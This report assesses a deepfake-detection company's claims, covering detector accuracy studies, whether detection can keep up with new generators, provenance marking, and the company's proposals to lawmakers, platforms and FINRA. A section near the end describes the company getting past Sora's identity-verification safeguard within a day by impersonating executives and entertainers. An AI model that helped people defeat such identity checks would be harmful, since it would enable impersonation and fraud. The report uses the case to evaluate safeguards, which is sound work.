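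The buyer should choose the threshold using one batch of calls and measure the error rates on another. Using the same batch for both would make the detector look more accurate than it is, because the threshold would have been chosen to fit those calls. Fakes that the software does not score should count as missed unless the bank verifies every unscored caller. The trial should also record how many seconds of speech the detector needs and how long it then takes to produce a score.

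### How commercial detectors did in 2024

An earlier test used fakes already in circulation. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had reported as suspicious during 2024. They tested 22 commercial models from seven suppliers, including Reality Defender. The best model for each medium reached 78% accuracy for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The supplement lists another image model at 86%, so the 82% seems to be for the image model with the best AUC.

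The researchers' contracts required them to hide which supplier achieved which result, so readers cannot tell in which categories, if any, Reality Defender had the best model. The company cannot fairly present these figures as its own.

The audio figure is probably too high. When Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace a suspicious recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. Fakes that could fool the detectors were therefore less likely to be counted as fakes in the test. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They estimate that trained analysts would reach at least 90%, which none of the commercial models did.

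Three graduate students, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, later showed in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) that a free image model could come close to the best commercial one. With better training settings, an existing model scored 81%, compared with 61% for always answering "fake". Their model had the advantage of being trained on 60% of the collection and tested on the rest, while the commercial suppliers had seen none of it. The result therefore doesn't show that a bank could download a free model and get 81% on next year's fakes. It does suggest that much of a commercial detector's value comes from recent training examples, which Chandra and colleagues also suspected.

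### Whether people do any better

Reality Defender argues that companies need software because people cannot spot deepfakes. At DEF CON 34, a hacker convention, the company showed hundreds of visitors 30 images and videos each and told them half were fake. Khambholia, a researcher at the company, reports that the average score was below 15 out of 30, which is worse than guessing.

The company made the fakes and chose the genuine items, so it could have picked especially misleading ones. An average below chance makes this more likely, because people who can't tell the difference should get about half right. Khambholia doesn't give the exact number of players or say whether they mostly missed fakes or mostly distrusted real media. There is also no score for the company's detector on the same 30 items.

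In a separate demonstration, the detector flagged every clip in which a visitor's face had been swapped live. Khambholia reports no results for genuine clips, and software that labeled every clip "fake" would have had the same result.

Trained people can do much better. In Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues' *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (2026), two professional investigators judged images without knowing the answers and beat all six public tools tested. The test did not include Reality Defender, and two investigators are a small sample. Call-centre agents have neither this training nor the time to study each caller.

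### Can detection keep up?

New generators appear all the time, and a detector trained on old fakes may not recognise their output. The case for buying from a specialist is that it can collect new fakes and retrain faster than a bank could. Reality Defender advises buyers to look for a detector that "retrains continuously as new models appear". Voices from ElevenLabs made up about 20% of the company's training data, according to Biometric Update.

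Miyachi and Uys measured what retraining achieved for BitMind's detector. They tested three versions on the same recent fakes and real media:

| Version | AUC, images | AUC, video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The later versions had trained on other media from the same generators, so the table shows that a detector can catch up with a generator once examples are available. The November 2025 row gives the detector's results before it had those examples. In another test, the April version caught 92% of fake images and 80% of fake videos generated more than two months after its release. That test included no real media, so it did not measure the false alarm rate.

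Between May and October 2026, the number of voice detectors with at least 95% accuracy on the Podonos test rose from 2 to 13. Many of these were new entrants, and Podonos used the same clips throughout, so the rise shows that good voice detectors exist but not that they keep up with new generators.

Detectors appear to be less reliable on unfamiliar fakes. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2025), and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea assessed 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. One detector, trained on celebrity faces, did much worse on other people. That weakness matters to a company trying to detect fakes of a finance chief who is not famous. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that voice detectors also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of synthetic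 speech.

Retraining also leaves gaps. On one set of images, BitMind's detector reached an AUC of at least 0.999 for 18 of 21 generators, but only 0.856 for one called Hourglass. A fraudster who finds such a generator can use it for every attack, so the average across generators overstates the protection. The vendor therefore has to find every gap, which is the strongest reason to doubt that detection can keep up.

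Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who works on deepfake detection, told CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors go out of date when they have not been trained on new kinds of data, and that scammers become good at hiding their traces. Lyu still supports detection work because it makes convincing fakes harder to produce, even if some criminals always get through.

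Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. He is warning about the scale of the problem, and his estimate is little help in judging fraud calls or how often detectors fail. Farid also founded GetReal, which sells deepfake detection, so he has a commercial interest in the estimate. A colleague there described its software to CJR as only one "layer of confirmation".

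Specialist vendors can probably keep up with common tools and catch many of their fakes, but fakes from new or obscure generators will sometimes get past them. How long each gap lasts matters more to a buyer than whether the vendor eventually catches up. A contract could require the vendor to report when it updates its models and how soon it covers major new generators. The buyer should also repeat its own test with new fakes every few months.

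### Marking media at the source

Provenance methods avoid some of this race by recording the origin of media when someone creates it. Deshmukh and colleagues describe two main approaches. Content Credentials use the C2PA standard to attach signed information about a file's origin. SynthID hides a signal in an AI generator's output, and software can later look for that signal.

Both work only if the maker takes part. A criminal can choose a generator that adds no mark, and much existing media has none, so a missing mark is not evidence that something is fake. Content Credentials are also attached to files, so a bank cannot use them to identify who is speaking on an ordinary phone call.

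Provenance is more useful for showing that media is genuine. For example, a company could sign its executives' video announcements, and staff could check the signature before believing one. The signature would show who issued the video and whether anyone had changed it since, however good the generators become. But signing would help only if staff refused to act on unsigned videos, and they would still need to confirm payment requests through a second channel.

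## Judging what the company asks of lawmakers and platforms

A buyer can tell its staff to ignore unsigned videos, but it cannot control what strangers post online about its executives or customers. Reality Defender wants the law to require social media platforms to find and remove deepfakes. It also wants financial regulators to treat detection as a normal part of fraud prevention. Both changes would bring the company business, which is a reason to check its arguments closely but does not make them wrong.

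### What Colman told the Senate

On 16 April 2024, Colman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on deepfakes in elections. That January, thousands of New Hampshire residents had received a call in which a fake President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. Colman's main demand, according to the official record (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2025), was that the law should make platforms responsible for urgently detecting and removing dangerous deepfakes, and penalise those that fail. He argued that corrections arrive too late, after a fake has reached millions of people.

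In the prepared statement for Reality Defender, Colman said that platforms only ask users to label their own AI-generated content and do nothing to those who refuse. This criticism is sound because someone who wants to deceive people has no reason to add a label.

Senator Josh Hawley asked what would help schoolgirls whose classmates had made fake nude images of them. Colman replied that YouTube already checks uploads for violence, child abuse images and copyrighted songs, so looking for AI-generated media would be one more check. He wanted regulations to "require the platforms themselves to use us". Hawley replied that platforms were full of real child abuse images despite their existing rules, and that they would change only if ordinary people could sue them.

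Colman also described a much milder "bare minimum", in which platforms would tell users that something might be fake and let them decide whether to see it. He returned to this idea when Senator Mazie Hirono asked about other countries' laws. Colman told the subcommittee that his software gives only a probability, which customers should use as one signal among many. That supports a warning much better than mandatory removal, because a platform can warn users that something may be fake without having to decide whether it is.

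Another witness, Rijul Gupta of the detection company Deep Media, pointed out that platforms cannot scan messages protected by end-to-end encryption. The published record includes written answers from Gupta and from Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI to later questions, but none from Colman.

Colman also backed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act and said it could have consequences for platforms. The current version would ban people, political committees and other entities from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, according to The Lobby News' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*. A platform that has never examined a video could argue that it did not knowingly distribute a fake, so the bill would punish some deception without creating the duty to detect that Colman asked for.

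### What Congress has done since

The 2024 bill did not become law. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 31 March 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee, according to LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*. It had gone no further by 3 August 2026, when the law firm Steptoe updated its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The tracker, which covers only selected federal AI bills, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The table gives statuses as of that date, except for the DEFIANCE Act's, which is from October.

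| Measure | Main effect | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes; makes platforms remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Law |
| DEFIANCE Act | Lets people sue those who make or share sexual deepfakes of them | Passed the Senate; in a House committee |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Bans knowingly distributing deceptive AI media about federal candidates | Introduced |
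| NO FAKES Act | Gives people rights over digital copies of their voice and appearance | Introduced |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | Bans digital impersonation with intent to defraud | Introduced |
| SCAM Act | Makes platforms take reasonable steps against fraudulent paid advertisements | Introduced |

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. Its criminal ban took effect immediately, and its duties for platforms began a year later, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act* by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. IAPP adds that almost every state has its own criminal rules on deepfakes. Few states require platforms to act, but a 2024 California law makes social media platforms investigate reports of sexual deepfakes and remove them within 30 days, according to Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025).

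The DEFIANCE Act would add damages of up to $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to assault, stalking or harassment. Colman (2026) points out in *The DEFIANCE Act* that victims can sue only after identifying a defendant, and that many deepfake creators are anonymous. The bill would not make platforms liable for their users' posts.

### The case for checking every upload

By May 2026, Colman had dropped the milder option. In *The Take It Down Act is Only the Beginning*, he calls removal on request "the floor" and says federal law should require platforms to detect sexual deepfakes at upload. His best argument is that removal on request leaves the victim to find and report each copy, often after other people have saved the image, while a platform can act before anyone sees it.

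Colman supports this with a comparison that misstates the law. He writes, as he also told the Senate, that federal law already requires platforms to detect child sexual abuse images. Platforms must report such images when they learn of them, but the reporting statute in the U.S. Code (2022) expressly does not require them to monitor their users. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* confirms that providers have no duty to search for the images. Many do so voluntarily.

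Congress had a reason to leave searching voluntary. If the law ordered companies to search people's files for evidence of crime, courts might treat the companies as government agents, and warrantless searches could then violate the Fourth Amendment. This objection to mandatory searches is probably weaker for public posts than for private messages and storage.

The comparison also omits a technical difference. Platforms find most known abuse images and most copyrighted songs by matching uploads to stored fingerprints of the originals. A new deepfake has no stored fingerprint, so the platform has to rely on a detector's estimate. After the first report, Congress could require platforms to use fingerprints to block new uploads of images they have already removed, which would spare victims much of the repeated reporting without requiring an AI detector.

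Colman's commercial interest is especially clear here. Gupta told the senators that he believed Reality Defender worked mainly with financial services and telecoms, while Deep Media worked with platforms. Requiring platforms to detect deepfakes could therefore open a large new market for Reality Defender. But people with nothing to sell make similar arguments. *Internet.gov*, a California Law Review article, argues that platforms do little about child abuse images because the law demands little of them and shields them from most lawsuits. If that is right, voluntary detection of deepfakes will probably fall short too. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict of interest by setting a performance standard and letting each platform choose, build or buy its own tools.

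A platform duty would help protect an organisation from impersonation mostly in public scams, such as a fake video of its chief executive promoting an investment. It would not have stopped the Arup fraud, because the criminals showed the fakes only in a private meeting. The SCAM Act is a narrower way to tackle public scams, because it covers paid advertisements on platforms.

### Free speech and wrongful removal

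Mandatory removal can conflict with the First Amendment, which protects much false, offensive and satirical speech. Ostrovsky (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* that a federal judge struck down a California law on election deepfakes in August 2025, after Elon Musk's company X sued on free-speech grounds. Jameson Spivack of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Ostrovsky that free-speech concerns help explain why labelling rules are more common than bans.

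The best reply is that a law can target specific harms instead of AI-generated media in general. Fraud is not protected speech, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images published without consent. The election bill that Colman supported makes exceptions for satire, parody and news reports that carry clear warnings, according to ModernAction's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*.

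Those limits make the law easier to defend but harder to enforce automatically, because a detector cannot tell whether a video is a joke or whether the person in it agreed to appear. Colman asked for the removal of "dangerous" deepfakes without defining the word, and his software does not measure danger, so someone would still have to judge each flagged video.

Even with narrow rules, platforms would remove some genuine media by mistake. Suppose people upload 10 million genuine videos to a platform each day and its detector has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, far below the rates independent tests have found for Reality Defender. If the platform removed everything the detector flagged, it would delete 10,000 genuine videos a day. Some could be evidence of a crime or police misconduct. Gupta warned the senators that people already have an incentive to dismiss real recordings as deepfakes, and an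 official removal would make that excuse more convincing.

Colman would reply that waiting also does harm. He told the Senate that a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon was shared millions of times before users flagged it, and that it briefly cut the stock market's value by $100 billion. Platforms could limit both harms by hiding a flagged post while a person reviews it and the uploader can appeal. The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act includes a similar safeguard, with penalties for false claims and a process for disputing removals.

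A duty to act on suspected deepfakes is much easier to justify for sexual content than for political media. Hiding a genuine intimate image for a day usually does little harm compared with leaving a fake one online, but hiding a genuine political video on the day before an election could do damage that no appeal can repair.

### What the Sora test can show

Colman says platforms will not fix the problem until regulations force them to. His company's most prominent evidence comes from a test of Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos that OpenAI launched on 30 September 2025. Sora let people put themselves in videos after an identity check meant to stop them from using anyone else's likeness. In Colman's *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*, Reality Defender says it passed this check by impersonating several people, including chief executives and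 entertainers, within a day of the launch. It also says its own detector flagged every fake.

OpenAI did not deny the result. It told Ostrovsky that the researchers had built a "sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening Sora, but Colman said that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. The public evidence is not enough to settle how much skill this takes, which matters because a check that stops everyone except specialists still has some value.

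The test is good evidence that one platform's identity check was weak at launch, and a useful warning to any organisation that relies on a similar check to open accounts. It does not support Colman's broader conclusion that companies that build AI generators cannot police their own output. The platform failed to verify who a user was. Recognising its own videos is easier for OpenAI, because it can mark each one when Sora creates it.

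The test reveals very little about Reality Defender's detector. The company made the fakes itself, did not say how many there were and reported no false alarm rate. A useful test would have mixed the fakes with genuine recordings of the same people, and someone outside the company would have kept the record of which were fake.

OpenAI tightened Sora's protections after a complaint from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake dread*. By March 2026, every Sora video carried visible and invisible signs of its origin, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). People could withdraw permission to use their likeness and see every video that included it, including other users' drafts. OpenAI did not publish a new test of the identity check. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, so nobody can repeat Reality Defender's test on the app.

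### What the EU AI Act requires

In the same post about Sora, Colman writes that the EU AI Act "requires deepfake detection". This is misleading, because Article 50, the part of the Act that covers deepfakes, requires disclosure.

Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can read, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Software must also be able to detect that the output is artificial, which may be what Colman had in mind. But this duty to make generated media recognisable does not oblige a bank to run a detector on its calls or a platform to scan its uploads.

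The EU AI Act requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. This duty applies to "deployers" in general, not specifically to platforms, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, but neither law prescribes a deepfake detector.

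These Article 50 duties took effect on 2 August 2026, after Colman wrote the post, although generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but it left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Fines for breaking them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

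If a salesperson tells a European bank that it needs a detector to comply with the AI Act, the bank should ask which article requires one.

### New rules for financial firms

The company's proposals on financial fraud matter more to most of its customers. Colman argues in *2,100% Surge in AI Fraud as Deepfake Regulation Lags* that deepfake laws focus on sexual images and elections and leave fraud against businesses largely unregulated. This is only partly true, because wire fraud is a federal crime whatever tools the criminal uses. The gap is in what financial firms must do to check who is calling, but the pending fraud bills concentrate on punishing impersonators.

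Colman addressed that gap in a 2025 letter to FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. In *FINRA Members Require Real-Time Deepfake Detection to Protect Investors*, he asks FINRA to recognise real-time detection as a "reasonable and necessary" part of fraud prevention. He proposes changing four rules, which cover supervision, financial exploitation of vulnerable adults, customer account information and money laundering. He also promotes Reality Defender's product as the way to comply.

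Colman's main example is a poor fit. FINRA fined SoFi Securities $1.1 million after criminals used stolen identities to open about 800 accounts and moved $8.6 million out of customers' accounts. He describes this as relatively basic fraud and argues that deepfakes would make it worse. The case shows that firms need better identity checks, but it does not show that a deepfake detector would have caught these criminals.

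He also wants a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for firms that install detection in good faith. There is a reasonable case for this, since a firm might avoid buying a detector if a missed alert could count against it in a dispute. But the protection could also reward a firm for buying a poor detector and never testing it. FINRA could limit it to firms that measure the detector's errors on their own calls and confirm risky requests through a second channel.

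The letter's most useful proposals would work without a detector. Colman asks FINRA to set clear procedures for confirming changes to account details and to require extra checks when a customer's trusted contact makes an unusual request. These rules would also work against human impersonators.
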